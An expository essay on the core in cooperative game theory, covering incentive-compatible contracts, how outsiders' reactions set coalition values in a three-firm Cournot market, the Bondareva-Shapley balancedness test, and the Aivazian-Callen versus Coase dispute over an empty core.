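Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2002), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, studied traders who sign contracts before anybody has private information and later report what they have learned. A contract is incentive compatible if each trader does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. In their model, a coalition can block only with an incentive-compatible contract.

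They found an example with three traders where no outcome passes this test. Each trader owns a different good, and the traders' tastes depend on which of two equally likely situations, s and t, occurs. Only trader 1 learns which. If everybody could see the situation, the grand coalition would be worth 12 and each pair would be worth 8 (adding the payoffs from both situations). This is the twelve-unit example at a = 8, where the core contains only (4, 4, 4).

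To reach 12, trader 1 has to hand over his good in situation s and keep it in situation t. Suppose that in situation s he receives one unit of each of the other two goods in return.

- In situation s, these two units are worth 2 to him, and so is his own good. He has no reason to lie.
- In situation t, his own good is worth only 1 to him. The two units might be worth 1.50, so he gains 0.50 by claiming that the situation is s.

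The contract could pay him 0.50 for reporting t, but then he would report t in situation s as well. Giving him less of the other goods in situation s would make him less keen to report s falsely, but even more keen to report t falsely. Forges and colleagues proved that every contract worth 12 has this problem, so the grand coalition is worth less than 12.

Each pair can still secure 8. Traders 2 and 3 have no private information. If trader 1 signs only with trader 2, he receives two units of a single good in situation s. In situation t, those units would be worth no more to him than his own good, so he tells the truth. Satisfying all three pairs takes at least 12, and less than 12 is available, so the core is empty.

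The core remains empty when the traders' tastes and the probabilities change slightly. But Forges and colleagues found that the core is usually not empty when traders can pay each other unlimited amounts of money. One reason is that people often own different amounts in different situations. A contract can require them to deposit their goods, so nobody can claim to own more than they do, and payments can then discourage them from claiming to own less. If money is limited, the core can be empty even when what people own varies in this way.

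The timing of the contracts also matters. Forges and colleagues note that if people negotiate after learning their private information, it is not clear who the players are, since the same trader may want different things after learning s than after learning t. Theorists have proposed several versions of the core for this stage, and one of them is also empty in this example. An analyst should therefore check what people know when they sign, especially if the core is already small.

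### Will a group that can do better sign?

A main objection from non-cooperative theorists is that outsiders may fight back against a coalition that leaves. But even if outsiders do nothing, the premise that a group will act on a better offer is hard to reconcile with the premise that agreements bind.

In the twelve-unit example at a = 9, the player left out of each pair's contract broke it up by offering one of the pair more. But if players 1 and 2 have already signed for 4.50 each, player 1 can't accept 5 from player 3, because the court will enforce the contract. This outcome lasts even though it is not in the core. The claim that only core outcomes last must therefore be about provisional agreements, not final contracts. Until negotiations end and the court can enforce their agreements, players can still drop them for something better, as Edgeworth's traders could when they recontracted.

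If contracts are final as soon as the players sign them, the outcome depends heavily on who meets whom first, and the core doesn't account for this. An analyst would then do better to model the bargaining directly.

Provisional agreements may not lead to the core either, even when it isn't empty. At a = 8, instead of settling on (4, 4, 4), the players could go round in a circle, much as they did at a = 9:

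- Players 2 and 3 agree on 4 each, which leaves player 1 with 0.
- Player 1 offers player 3 a contract that pays 5 to player 3 and 3 to player 1. Player 2 now has 0.
- Player 2 offers player 1 a contract that pays 4.50 to player 1 and 3.50 to player 2. Player 3 now has 0.
- Player 3 offers player 2 a contract that pays 4 to each of them, and they are back where they started.

Both signatories gain at every step, so these are all valid blocks. The three players could have signed a better contract together at any point, because the pair contracts waste 4 of the 12 units. But the premises imply only that some group will leave, not which of the several that could. The players may also foresee the circle. Player 3, who starts with 4, might turn down the offer of 5 if he expects to have nothing one step later. In that case, a group that could gain immediately does not leave.

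An outcome must therefore be in the core to be stable, as long as the premises hold and agreements are still provisional. Otherwise, some group has a reason to leave. The players may still not reach a core outcome, and when there are many core outcomes, as there are at a = 6, the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Ray and Vohra observe that theorists have traditionally used blocking to undermine proposed arrangements. They think it can also describe part of the negotiation that leads to an agreement, but then the analyst has to specify who can move at each point and how far ahead the players look.

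## Working out what each group can secure on its own

The argument for the core takes the coalition values as known. They are known in the twelve-unit example, because a pair earns *a* whatever the third player does. But a coalition's earnings often depend on what outsiders do. If two firms walk out of cartel talks, they still compete with the third, and their profit depends on how much it sells. To give the pair a value, the analyst has to assume how the third firm will behave. Depending on that assumption, the same market can have a very large core or an empty one.

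### A market with three firms

Suppose three firms sell an identical good that costs nothing to produce. Each chooses its output without seeing the others' choices, and the price is 12 minus total output. Economists call this Cournot competition. A firm's best output is half the difference between 12 and the other firms' total output. In a Nash equilibrium, every firm produces its best output given the others' output.

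- If the firms stay separate, each produces 3. The price is 3 and each firm earns 9.
- If two firms form a cartel, the market has two sellers. Each produces 4 at a price of 4, so the cartel earns 16 and the single firm also earns 16.
- If all three join, they produce 6 at a price of 6 and earn 36.

Each of k independent sellers earns 144/(k + 1)². *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) derives a more general formula that allows firms to have different costs.

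Firm 3 earns 9 when firms 1 and 2 compete and 16 when they collude, so their agreement has an externality. A partition function records such effects by giving each coalition a value for every way the other players might group themselves. Here it has ten entries, since each single firm has two possible values. The usual core is defined using a characteristic function, which has only seven entries, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one value per coalition.

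### Outsiders who do their worst

The oldest rules take the word "secure" literally. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, trace two of them to Aumann's work of 1959. Under the alpha rule, a coalition S picks a joint strategy and the outsiders then do whatever hurts it most. Under the beta rule, the outsiders move first and S replies:

- alpha value of S = max over S's strategies of (min over outsiders' strategies of S's total payoff)
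- beta value of S = min over outsiders' strategies of (max over S's strategies of S's total payoff)

Beta is never lower than alpha, because S can do no worse by seeing the outsiders' move first. Suppose S gets 1 if it matches the outsiders' choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise. Its alpha value is 0 and its beta value is 1. (If both sides can randomise, both values are one half.)

The two rules agree in the three-firm market. A single firm can produce 12 units and push the price to 0, so every coalition smaller than the grand coalition has a value of 0. The core therefore contains every division of 36 in which no firm gets a negative amount, including (36, 0, 0). Chan gets the same result for any number of firms with different costs, so even the lowest-cost producer might have to accept almost nothing.

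However, if firms 1 and 2 leave, firm 3 earns 0 by flooding the market and can earn 16 by competing normally. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason for outsiders to be this "bloodthirsty", or for the coalition to fear that they will be. They make the point with two firms. If the market above had only two sellers, each would earn 16 without an agreement, and they could earn 36 together with one. The alpha-core includes (30, 6), but the firm offered 6 would not sign, because it can expect 16 if it breaks off talks.

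Ray and Vohra make a similar criticism of beta and of strong equilibrium. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a firm that leaves before anybody has signed cannot expect the others to act as if the agreement were in force.

When von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the characteristic function, they had doubts about assuming that outsiders want to harm the coalition. Ray quotes them as writing that this desire "is by no means obvious", because outsiders would more naturally want to increase their own payoff. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two aims coincide. For other games, von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that threatening losses can pressure an opponent into paying compensation. They admitted that this argument did not justify the procedure and hoped that "success in examples" would.

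Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, give an example where alpha does badly. Three political parties face a financial crisis so severe that any coalition government would leave its members with a total loss. If none forms, a caretaker takes over and each party gets 0. A government of the middle and right parties would lose 1 in total, and a government of left and right would lose 50. The middle party would lose 1 if left and right governed without it. Under alpha, the middle party may accept a loss of 1 in a government with the right because it fears that left and right would otherwise govern together, even though they would have to lose 50 to punish it.

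Binding contracts may not be enough to make alpha's threats believable. Firms 2 and 3 could sign a contract to flood the market if firm 1 leaves, but once it has left, both would want to cancel the contract and could do so by mutual consent. If two firms leave together, the remaining firm has nobody to sign such a contract with.

The alpha-core is still useful for ruling outcomes out. A coalition that can block an outcome with its alpha value can block it whatever the outsiders do, so an outcome outside the alpha-core is unstable under every assumption about them. An outcome inside the alpha-core, such as (36, 0, 0), can be unstable under some assumptions.

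### Outsiders who compete normally

Under the gamma rule, each outsider acts alone in its own interest, while the coalition plays as one player. The coalition's value is its total payoff in the resulting Nash equilibrium. Chander first developed the rule with Henry Tulkens for a model of pollution, which is why it also appears in work on climate treaties. *Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander, 2010) sets out the rule for general games.

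In the market, a lone firm now has a value of 9 and a pair has a value of 16. The gamma-core consists of all divisions of 36 that give each firm at least 9. Pairs add no further restriction, since two firms with at least 9 each already have 18, more than the pair's value of 16. So (12, 12, 12) and (18, 9, 9) are in the core and (20, 8, 8) is not. Chander proves that the gamma-core is not empty for a broad class of such markets, including markets where firms have different costs.

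Under the delta rule, the outsiders stay together as one coalition. If firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 remain a cartel, so firm 1 faces one competitor instead of two and earns 16. The same holds for each firm, so the three together need 48. Only 36 is available, so the delta-core is empty. Chan shows that this happens whenever there are more than two firms and their costs are close enough together. A cartel of the whole industry can survive the delta rule if some firms have much higher costs than others, because a high-cost firm earns little on its own.

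Chander shows that a coalition's gamma value is never below its beta value. In both cases the coalition makes its best reply to the outsiders' actions, but under beta the outsiders choose the actions that leave it worst off. Higher coalition values make a core smaller, so the gamma-core always lies inside the beta-core, which lies inside the alpha-core.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also study the lambda rule of Sergio Currarini and Marco Marini, in which the coalition moves first and each outsider then responds on its own. In the market, a lone firm would commit to 6 units, the other two would respond with 2 each, and the lone firm would earn 12. A pair that moved first would earn 18. The only division that gives every firm at least 12 is (12, 12, 12), so the core shrinks to a single point. The result is neat, but it is hard to see why a firm that leaves the talks should get to move first.

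### What outsiders would choose to do

The gamma and delta rules differ on what firms 2 and 3 do after firm 1 leaves. Firms 2 and 3 would earn 9 each, or 18 in total, if they separated, but only 16 in total as a cartel. The cartel does worse because when it cuts joint output from 6 to 4 to raise the price, firm 1 expands from 3 to 4, so the price rises only from 3 to 4. Since 16 is not enough to give both firms the 9 they can get by separating, they separate, and firm 1 should expect 9. Of the two rules, only the gamma rule correctly predicts the outsiders' behaviour in this market.

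Huang and Sjöström (2003), in *Consistent solutions for cooperative games with externalities*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general definition, the recursive core. When a coalition leaves, the outsiders face a smaller game among themselves, and the analyst assumes that they reach a core outcome of that game. The calculation starts with the smallest groups of outsiders and works up:

1. If firms 1 and 2 leave together, firm 3 is alone and has nothing to decide. The pair earns 16.
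2. If firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 play a two-player game where each can get 9 alone and they can get 16 together. Its only core outcome is for them to separate and earn 9 each.
3. Firm 1 is therefore worth 9, and so are the others by symmetry. The recursive core of the whole market contains the divisions of 36 that give each firm at least 9.

If the outsiders' game has several core outcomes, Huang and Sjöström use the one worst for the coalition that left.

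| What outsiders do | Value of one firm | Value of a pair | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their worst (alpha, beta) | 0 | 0 | Every division without negative shares |
| Act singly (gamma) | 9 | 16 | Every division that gives each firm at least 9 |
| Stay together (delta) | 16 | 16 | Empty |
| Respond in their own interest (recursive) | 9 | 16 | The same as gamma |
| Act singly, after the coalition has moved (lambda) | 12 | 18 | Only (12, 12, 12) |

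The gamma and recursive cores can differ when there are more firms. Suppose six firms sell in the same market and one leaves. The other five would earn about 2.94 each if they all separated, or 14.7 in total, but 16 as a single cartel, so complete separation is no longer a core outcome for them. Under the recursive definition, the five either stay together or split into a cartel of three and a cartel of two. The firm that left earns 16 in the first case and 9 in the second. Even if each firm expects only 9, the six need 54 in total and only 36 is available, so the recursive core is empty. The gamma-core is not empty, because it assigns a lone firm only 2.94, and dividing the 36 equally gives each firm 6.

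The recursive definition can also fail to produce a value. Huang and Sjöström report an example by Debraj Ray with four players. If player 1 leaves, the other three can earn 6 together, any two of them can earn 5, and each earns 0 alone. This is the twelve-unit example at a = 10 with every amount halved, and its core is empty. The definition therefore doesn't predict what these three will do, so it gives player 1 no value, even if player 1 would earn 5 whatever they did. Kóczy, in *The Core in Normal Form Games*, deals with such cases by calculating two cores, one for coalitions optimistic about the outsiders' reaction and one for coalitions pessimistic about it. Both give player 1 a value of 5 in Ray's example.

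Chander gives another argument for expecting outsiders to separate, even if they would earn more by staying together. In his model, three players decide in each period whether to join a coalition, and those who join can then dissolve it. If everybody is separate, they try again in the next period. Suppose they all expect a gamma-core division once all three have joined. If one player stays out, the other two can keep their smaller coalition or dissolve it and wait. A gamma-core division gives them at least as much in total as the smaller coalition is worth, so they have good reason to dissolve it and wait, and the player who stayed out gains nothing from their cooperation.

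However, players lose nothing by waiting in this model, and each can always reconsider joining. If the player who left could commit to staying out for good, the other two might as well keep their coalition, as they do in a public-goods example by Eric Maskin. The argument is also partly circular, since the two players dissolve their coalition only because they already expect the grand coalition to form on gamma-core terms.

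### When separation is not credible

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of bargaining among agents who cannot communicate, includes a simple game in which the gamma rule goes wrong. Payoffs in this game are additively separable. Each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, so one player's action never changes the effect of another's. The three-firm market isn't like this, because each firm's output changes the price that the others receive. Utility is not transferable, so players can benefit each other only through their actions.

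Player 3 has only one sensible action. Players 1 and 2 each have three, and these are the payoffs when both choose the same one:

- If both pursue their own separate goals, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). This is the only Nash equilibrium.
- If both pursue a goal they share with each other, the payoffs are (8, 8, 5).
- If both choose a compromise that includes player 3, the payoffs are (6, 6, 17).

Suppose outsiders always play their Nash equilibrium strategies. Player 3 can then get 15 by leaving, because players 1 and 2 would go on pursuing their separate goals. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by leaving together. A core outcome would therefore have to give players 1, 2 and 3 at least 8, 8 and 15. But players 1 and 2 can both get 8 only by pursuing their shared goal, which gives player 3 only 5, so the core is empty.

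Player 3's claim to 15 is doubtful because, if player 3 left, players 1 and 2 would do better to cooperate with each other, and player 3 would get 5. If player 3's value is 5, the outcome (8, 8, 5) is in the core.

Treutlein proves that when payoffs are additively separable, the alpha-core is never empty, and neither is a smaller core that rules out pure threats. In this smaller core, outsiders may form any coalitions but choose only actions that are efficient for their own coalition, and the departing group expects the worst of these actions. This seems a better rule than alpha for such games, since it allows for cooperation between players 1 and 2 without assuming that anyone sets out to do harm.

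Firms 2 and 3 would separate if firm 1 left, whereas Treutlein's players 1 and 2 would form a coalition if player 3 left. An analyst who applies one rule to every game will therefore get one of these examples wrong. It is safer to work out what the outsiders would gain from each arrangement, as the recursive core requires, though this takes longer and sometimes gives no answer.

### From coalition values back to strategies

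An analyst may also know the coalition values but not the game behind them, as in the twelve-unit example. Chan asks when such values could have come from a game with strategies. He considers every way of grouping the players, treats each group as a single player that maximises its members' total payoff, and looks for the equilibrium between the groups. A non-cooperative game implements a list of coalition values if these equilibria give every coalition its listed value.

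Chan proves that such a game exists for every strictly superadditive partition function, meaning that two coalitions always earn more by merging if the other players' groupings stay the same. For characteristic functions, which have no externalities, it is enough that merging never lowers their combined earnings.

His construction gives each player one strategy for every coalition the player could belong to. If two players are worth 0 alone and 4 together, each can choose "alone" or "together". In one version of the game, the payoffs are (2, 2) if both choose "together" and (0, 0) if both choose "alone". If they choose differently, the one who chose "alone" gets 3 and the other gets −4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better with "alone" whatever the other chooses, even though the pair's total is highest when both choose "together".

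The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three-firm market is a non-cooperative game, yet it fails the condition because two firms earn a total of 18 apart and 16 together. Chan reasons that a merged coalition can always do what its parts did before. Firms 2 and 3 could agree to keep producing 3 units each, but if firm 1 still produced 3, their best joint output would be 4.5. Firm 1 expects them to cut output, so it increases its own. Merging therefore changes what outsiders expect, even if the outsiders don't regroup.

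Chan also compares the market with one where firms compete by setting prices. If the three firms here did so, any two independent sellers would undercut each other until the price reached 0. Every coalition smaller than the grand coalition would then earn 0 through ordinary competition, without anybody making a threat. The core would again contain every division of 36 with no negative shares.

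## Testing whether the core is empty, and what follows if it is

Once every coalition has a value, the next step is to check whether any division gives each coalition at least that value. In the twelve-unit example, no player can receive more than 12 − a, so the three players can share out all 12 units only if a is at most 8. This calculation is short because there are only three players and they are identical. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 found a test that works for any finite number of players with transferable utility.

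### Balancing weights

Suppose each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and a coalition that works for half a unit earns half its value. In the twelve-unit example, each pair could work together for half a unit. This would use all of every player's time, since each player belongs to two pairs. Each pair would earn a/2, for a total of 3a/2. At a = 9 that is 13.5, more than the 12 that the three players earn as a grand coalition.

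The halves are balancing weights. In general, the analyst gives each coalition S a weight δ(S) of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. A game is balanced if, for every such choice of weights,

v(N) ≥ the sum of δ(S) × v(S) over all coalitions S.

By the Bondareva-Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced.

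Some weights give weak conditions. With a weight of 1 on players 1 and 2 as a pair and 1 on player 3 alone, the condition is only that a be at most 12. The three half-weights give the stricter limit of 8. Gonzalez and Grabisch (2013), in *Multicoalitional solutions*, report that game theorists commonly read the weights as shares of time, but players in the actual game don't need to be able to divide their time this way. The weights are used to add up the claims of overlapping coalitions without counting anybody twice.

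### Why the test works

It is easy to see that a game with a non-empty core must be balanced, and Ray does it in a few lines. Suppose x is in the core, so that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. Multiply each of these inequalities by δ(S) and add them up. On the left, player i's share appears once for every coalition that contains i, multiplied by that coalition's weight. These weights add up to 1, so the left side is x(N), which equals v(N). In the twelve-unit example,

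(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ + x₃)/2 + (x₂ + x₃)/2 = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 12.

Each bracket is at least a in a core division, so 12 ≥ 3a/2.

For the other direction, the analyst has to show that a balanced game always has a core division. Madiman (2008), in *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory*, gives a short proof by linear programming, the study of how to make a total as large or as small as possible subject to linear inequalities. It compares two problems:

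- **Cheapest payments.** Choose payments x with the smallest possible total, subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, including the grand coalition.
- **Best use of time.** Choose balancing weights that make the weighted sum of coalition values as large as possible.

The two problems are duals, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimal value. If the game is balanced, no choice of weights gives more than v(N), so the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition is at most v(N). It is also at least v(N), because the grand coalition is one of those coalitions. The payments that achieve this minimum therefore share out exactly v(N) and satisfy every coalition, so they are a core division.

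At a = 9, both problems have the answer 13.5. Weights of one half on each pair give this value in one problem, and payments of 4.5 to each player give it in the other. The players have 12 to divide, which is 1.5 less than they need to satisfy every pair.

Ray proves the same direction geometrically, by treating each game as a point in space and separating the games with a non-empty core from a game whose core is empty. He also notes that without transferable utility, a version of balancedness is still sufficient for a non-empty core, but not necessary.

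### Games with and without a core

When a coalition's value depends only on its size, let v(s) be the value of any coalition with s members. The core is then non-empty exactly when no coalition has a higher value per head than the grand coalition, that is, when v(n)/n ≥ v(s)/s for every size s. If this holds, an equal division satisfies every coalition. If it fails for some size s, equal balancing weights on all coalitions of that size give a weighted sum of n × v(s)/s, which exceeds v(n), so the core is empty.

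The twelve-unit example passes when 12/3 ≥ a/2, which again gives a ≤ 8. In the three-firm market of the previous section, the gamma rule gives coalitions of one, two and three firms values per head of 9, 8 and 12, so the core is non-empty. The delta rule gives 16, 8 and 12, so the core is empty.

The core is always empty when an odd number of voters divide 1 unit and any majority can take all of it. With five voters, for example, an equal division gives each voter 1/5, but any three can take the whole unit and get 1/3 each. The twelve-unit example at a = 12 is the same game with three voters. Ray connects this result to the lack of stable outcomes when people vote on policies with several dimensions. If one voter belongs to every winning coalition, however, the core includes the division that gives that voter everything, because a coalition without the voter earns nothing and a coalition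 with the voter already has the whole unit.

In a convex game, players gain more from joining larger groups. Formally, for any coalitions S and T,

v(S or T together) + v(the players in both) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The twelve-unit example is convex when a is at most 6, which can be checked by taking S = {1, 2} and T = {1, 3}. Convex games always have a non-empty core. If the players arrive one at a time and each receives the amount that their arrival adds, the resulting division is in the core. At a = 6, the first player gets 0 and the other two get 6 each, and (0, 6, 6) is a corner of the core. The method works because when a member of any coalition S arrives, the players already present include all the earlier members of S and perhaps some outsiders. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much to this group as to the earlier members of S alone, so the members of S together receive at least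 v(S).

Madiman notes that in a convex game these orders of arrival give exactly the corners of the core. Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the core to be nonempty. At a = 7 the same procedure gives (0, 7, 5), which players 1 and 3 can block because together they could earn 7 instead of 5. However, (4, 4, 4) is still in the core.

The other large class of balanced games comes from markets where traders own goods and money and each trader's utility is concave, which means that a trader values the average of two bundles at least as much as the average of their separate values. To see why these markets are always balanced, take any balancing weights δ(S) and find the best trade for each coalition S. Let every trader put the fraction δ(S) of their goods into the best trade of each coalition S they belong to. Each trader's fractions add up to 1, so this uses up everyone's goods exactly.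 Each trader ends up with a weighted average of the bundles they would have received in the separate coalitions, and by concavity it is worth at least the weighted average of those bundles' values. The grand coalition can carry out this plan, so v(N) is at least the weighted sum of the values v(S).

Shapley and Shubik proved in 1969 that, conversely, a game comes from some market of this kind if it has a non-empty core and so does the smaller game among the members of each coalition. Wooders (1994), in *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups*, uses this equivalence to connect large games in general with markets. The proof that markets have non-empty cores depends on being able to divide goods into fractions. Two people who must do a job together in person can't be divided this way, and games with an empty core are often of this kind.

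### Checking many players

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is more than a billion for 30 players, and there are infinitely many ways to choose balancing weights. The analyst can avoid checking every choice of weights by testing only the minimal balanced collections. A collection of coalitions is balanced if positive balancing weights exist for exactly those coalitions, and a balanced collection is minimal if no smaller collection inside it is balanced. Each minimal balanced collection has only one set of weights, and a game that passes the test for all of them passes it for every choice of weights.

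With three players, there are six minimal balanced collections: the grand coalition, the three players separately, the three ways of splitting them into a pair and a single player, and the three pairs together, each with a weight of one half. Ray points out that if separate groups never lose by merging, the analyst can skip every collection that contains two coalitions with no member in common, which leaves only the three pairs to check.

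Unfortunately, the number of minimal collections grows very quickly. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, list the counts:

| Players | Coalitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 132,422,036 |

An analyst with seven players and known values is better off solving the "cheapest payments" problem directly than checking 132 million minimal collections. The problem has only seven unknowns and 127 inequalities, so a computer solves it immediately. The minimal collections are more useful for finding a condition that covers a whole family of games, such as a ≤ 8. They also give a short proof that a core is empty, since one failing collection is enough.

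For larger numbers of players, even writing down the coalition values can be impractical, so it helps to know classes of games where a few values settle whether the core is empty. In any game, a core division can't give player i more than v(N) minus the value of the coalition of all the others, because they could block it. If the core is nonempty, these maximum amounts must add up to at least v(N). This check is decisive in the twelve-unit example, where each maximum is 12 − a, but in most games passing it doesn't guarantee a nonempty core. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) proves that for one class, whose members can have empty cores, the players' contributions to the grand coalition determine whether the core is empty. With 20 players, the test requires 21 coalition values instead of about a million.

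### The same theorem from asset pricing

*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Cornet and Pintér, November 2026) derives the Bondareva-Shapley theorem from a result in finance, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Under the asset pricing theorem, a market offers no arbitrage, or riskless profit, exactly when some consistent way of valuing future payments fits the market's prices.

Suppose each player is a state of the world that might occur tomorrow, and each coalition S is a ticket that pays a fixed prize if one of the states in S occurs. A dealer will buy the ticket for S at price v(S), and sells the ticket for N, which pays out in every state, at price v(N).

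In the twelve-unit example at a = 9, a trader can buy the sure ticket for 12 and sell the dealer half a ticket on each pair of states at 4.5 apiece. Whichever state occurs, two of the three half-tickets win, so the trader owes one full prize, which the sure ticket covers. The trader makes a riskless profit of 13.5 − 12 = 1.5, which is also how much more the three players would need to satisfy every pair. Balancedness rules out such profits. A core division is then a list of prices, one for each state, that add up to v(N) and make every ticket worth at least what the dealer would pay for it.

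Cornet and Pintér begin with the mirror image, where v(S) is what a ticket costs to buy, and convert the result into one about the core. Their derivation also covers games with infinitely many players, as long as the coalition values don't fall without limit. Without that condition the result can fail, as they show with a game whose players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A finite coalition is worth the number of its members, and a coalition that leaves out only finitely many players is worth minus the number it leaves out. This game is balanced, and the only division that satisfies every coalition gives each player 1. But the group totals then grow without bound, which the definition of the core for infinite games excludes, so the core is empty.

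### What an empty core means

Game theorists interpret an empty core in two ways. The first is that no agreement will last, so at a = 9 the players would keep replacing one pair's contract with another's, as they did in the signing game. The second is that the core fails to predict anything, because it contains no outcome and its definition doesn't specify how long the players will haggle, what they will earn in the meantime or where they will stop.

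The first reading follows from the premises behind the core, but only while agreements are provisional and groups can form freely. Most real negotiations do end, and when one ends despite an empty core, the cause must be something the coalition values leave out, such as a deadline, the cost of another meeting, a contract that was already final or a player's fear of ending up alone. An empty core is therefore a warning that the coalition values alone can't explain the outcome and that such details will matter a great deal.

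Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but an empty core stays empty even when they do. Suppose the three players sign a contract to draw lots for the 12 units. Their average payoffs still add up to 12, so at least one pair expects no more than 8 between them and would rather sign a contract for 9. A Nash equilibrium always exists because it only has to rule out gains for players who change strategy alone. A strong equilibrium must also rule out gains for groups that change strategy together, so it may not exist. Nash's weaker requirement also allows many equilibria in games such as the signing game.

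### The dispute over the Coase theorem

Economists argued about what an empty core means in a debate on the Coase theorem. This is the claim, named after the economist Ronald Coase, that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the legal rights. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a counterexample with two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C, whose costs rise with the smoke. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, set out the numbers, in dollars of profit:

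| Firms in the agreement | Joint profit | Gain over acting separately |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0 |
| B | 8,000 | 0 |
| C | 24,000 | 0 |
| A and B | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 | 4,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| A, B and C | 40,000 | 5,000 |

The most profitable plan is for both factories to close, which leaves the laundry earning 40,000. If the factories are liable for the smoke, they will close, because they could pay the laundry at most 15,000 for permission to operate, and the smoke would cost it 16,000.

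If the factories are not liable, the laundry has to pay them to close, and the core is empty. The values of the three pairs, each weighted by one half, add up to 41,000, but only 40,000 is available. To make the comparison with the twelve-unit example easier, the last column of the table subtracts what each firm earns alone. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) notes that adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each player shifts the core but does not change whether it is empty. After the subtraction, each pair gains 80% of what all three gain. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) uses this form of the example, which is the twelve-unit example at a = 9.6.

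Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would go on recontracting forever. Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, replied the same year that he accepted their arithmetic but not their conclusion. He started from their division of the 40,000, which gives 4,750 to A, 9,750 to B and 25,500 to C, and followed the recontracting step by step:

1. B and C receive 35,250 between them and can earn 36,000 together. They leave and split the gain, so B has 10,125, C has 25,875 and A falls back to 3,000.
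2. A and C now have 28,875 and can earn 31,000. They split that gain, so A has 4,062.50, C has 26,937.50 and B falls back to 8,000.
3. A and B now have 12,062.50 and can earn 15,000. A moves to 5,531.25, B moves to 9,468.75 and C falls back to 24,000. Then B and C start again.

Coase calculated six rounds of this and found that average profits settle at about 4,333 for A, 9,333 for B and 25,333 for C, each less than the firm's share in the original agreement. He argued that the firms could work this out too, and so would prefer the agreement.

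This doesn't quite remove the problem, because B and C still gain 750 between them immediately when they leave. Coase said he would not insist on the point. His stronger argument was that the contracts in Aivazian and Callen's example are odd because anybody can break them at will. A normal contract would run for some years and include penalties. Suppose A and B must each pay C 10,000 per period if they reopen, and C must pay 20,000 to whichever firm it leaves out of a two-party deal. If B and C then leave, their 36,000 shrinks to 16,000, so they stay.

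Aivazian and Callen assume that contracts are provisional, while Coase assumes they are final, and each conclusion follows from its assumption. Penalties explain why a three-way contract survives once the firms have signed it, but not why they would agree on that division or why two of them wouldn't sign a binding contract first. Binding contracts can still lead to an efficient result. If B and C have signed for 36,000, A earns 3,000 and the total is 39,000. All three can then gain by agreeing to replace that contract with one worth 40,000. Guzzini and Palestrini report that Peter Bernholz made a general argument of this kind in the 1990s. The division will depend on who signed first, since A can now gain at most 1,000.

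Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, thought that Aivazian and Callen had made a mistake in logic. He read the Coase theorem as the claim that any equilibrium is efficient if everybody can make joint decisions at no cost. This is trivially true when there is no equilibrium, because an empty set has no inefficient members. Vind is right about this version of the theorem, but it gives no reason to expect the laundry and the factories to reach an agreement. People usually cite the theorem for the stronger claim that the parties will reach one, and Aivazian and Callen's example does count against that claim.

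### How likely is the problem, and do costs cure it?

Robson shows that the core would not be empty if the two factories could earn 12,000 together instead of 15,000, because the half-weights on the pairs would then give 39,500. He also calculated that a three-player game has a non-empty core with probability 5/6 if each pair's gain, as a fraction of the gain from full cooperation, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The core is non-empty when the three fractions add up to no more than 2.

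This calculation assumes that the values of the three pairs are independent. If all three always have the same value, as in the twelve-unit example, a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12, and the probability that the core is non-empty falls to 2/3. With more players there are more coalitions to satisfy, so the figure for three players is probably a poor guide to larger negotiations.

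Coase ended his reply by comparing the study of a world without transaction costs to the "minute inspection of the entrails of a goose". Some readers took him to mean that the empty core disappears once bargaining is costly. In 2003 Aivazian and Callen answered that costs can make it more likely. They assumed that forming a coalition of x players costs xᵏ, with k greater than 1, so that costs rise faster than the number of players. Guzzini and Palestrini worked through other values of k. The twelve-unit example shows the pattern:

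- If k = 2, a pair pays 4 and the grand coalition pays 9. The core is non-empty only if a is at most 6, instead of 8.
- If k = 1, a pair pays 2 and the grand coalition pays 3. The limit stays at 8.
- If k = 0, every coalition pays 1. The limit rises to 8⅓.

The extra cost of bringing in the third player is therefore what matters. Robson proved that with three players, some set of costs always restores the core. In the factory example, he sets the cost at 3,000 for the three-way agreement and about 2,667 for each pair. This leaves the three firms with 37,000, and exactly one division satisfies every pair, with each firm gaining about 667 over what it earns alone. But the costs use up 3,000 of the 5,000 that cooperation was worth, so restoring the core is hardly a reason to welcome them.

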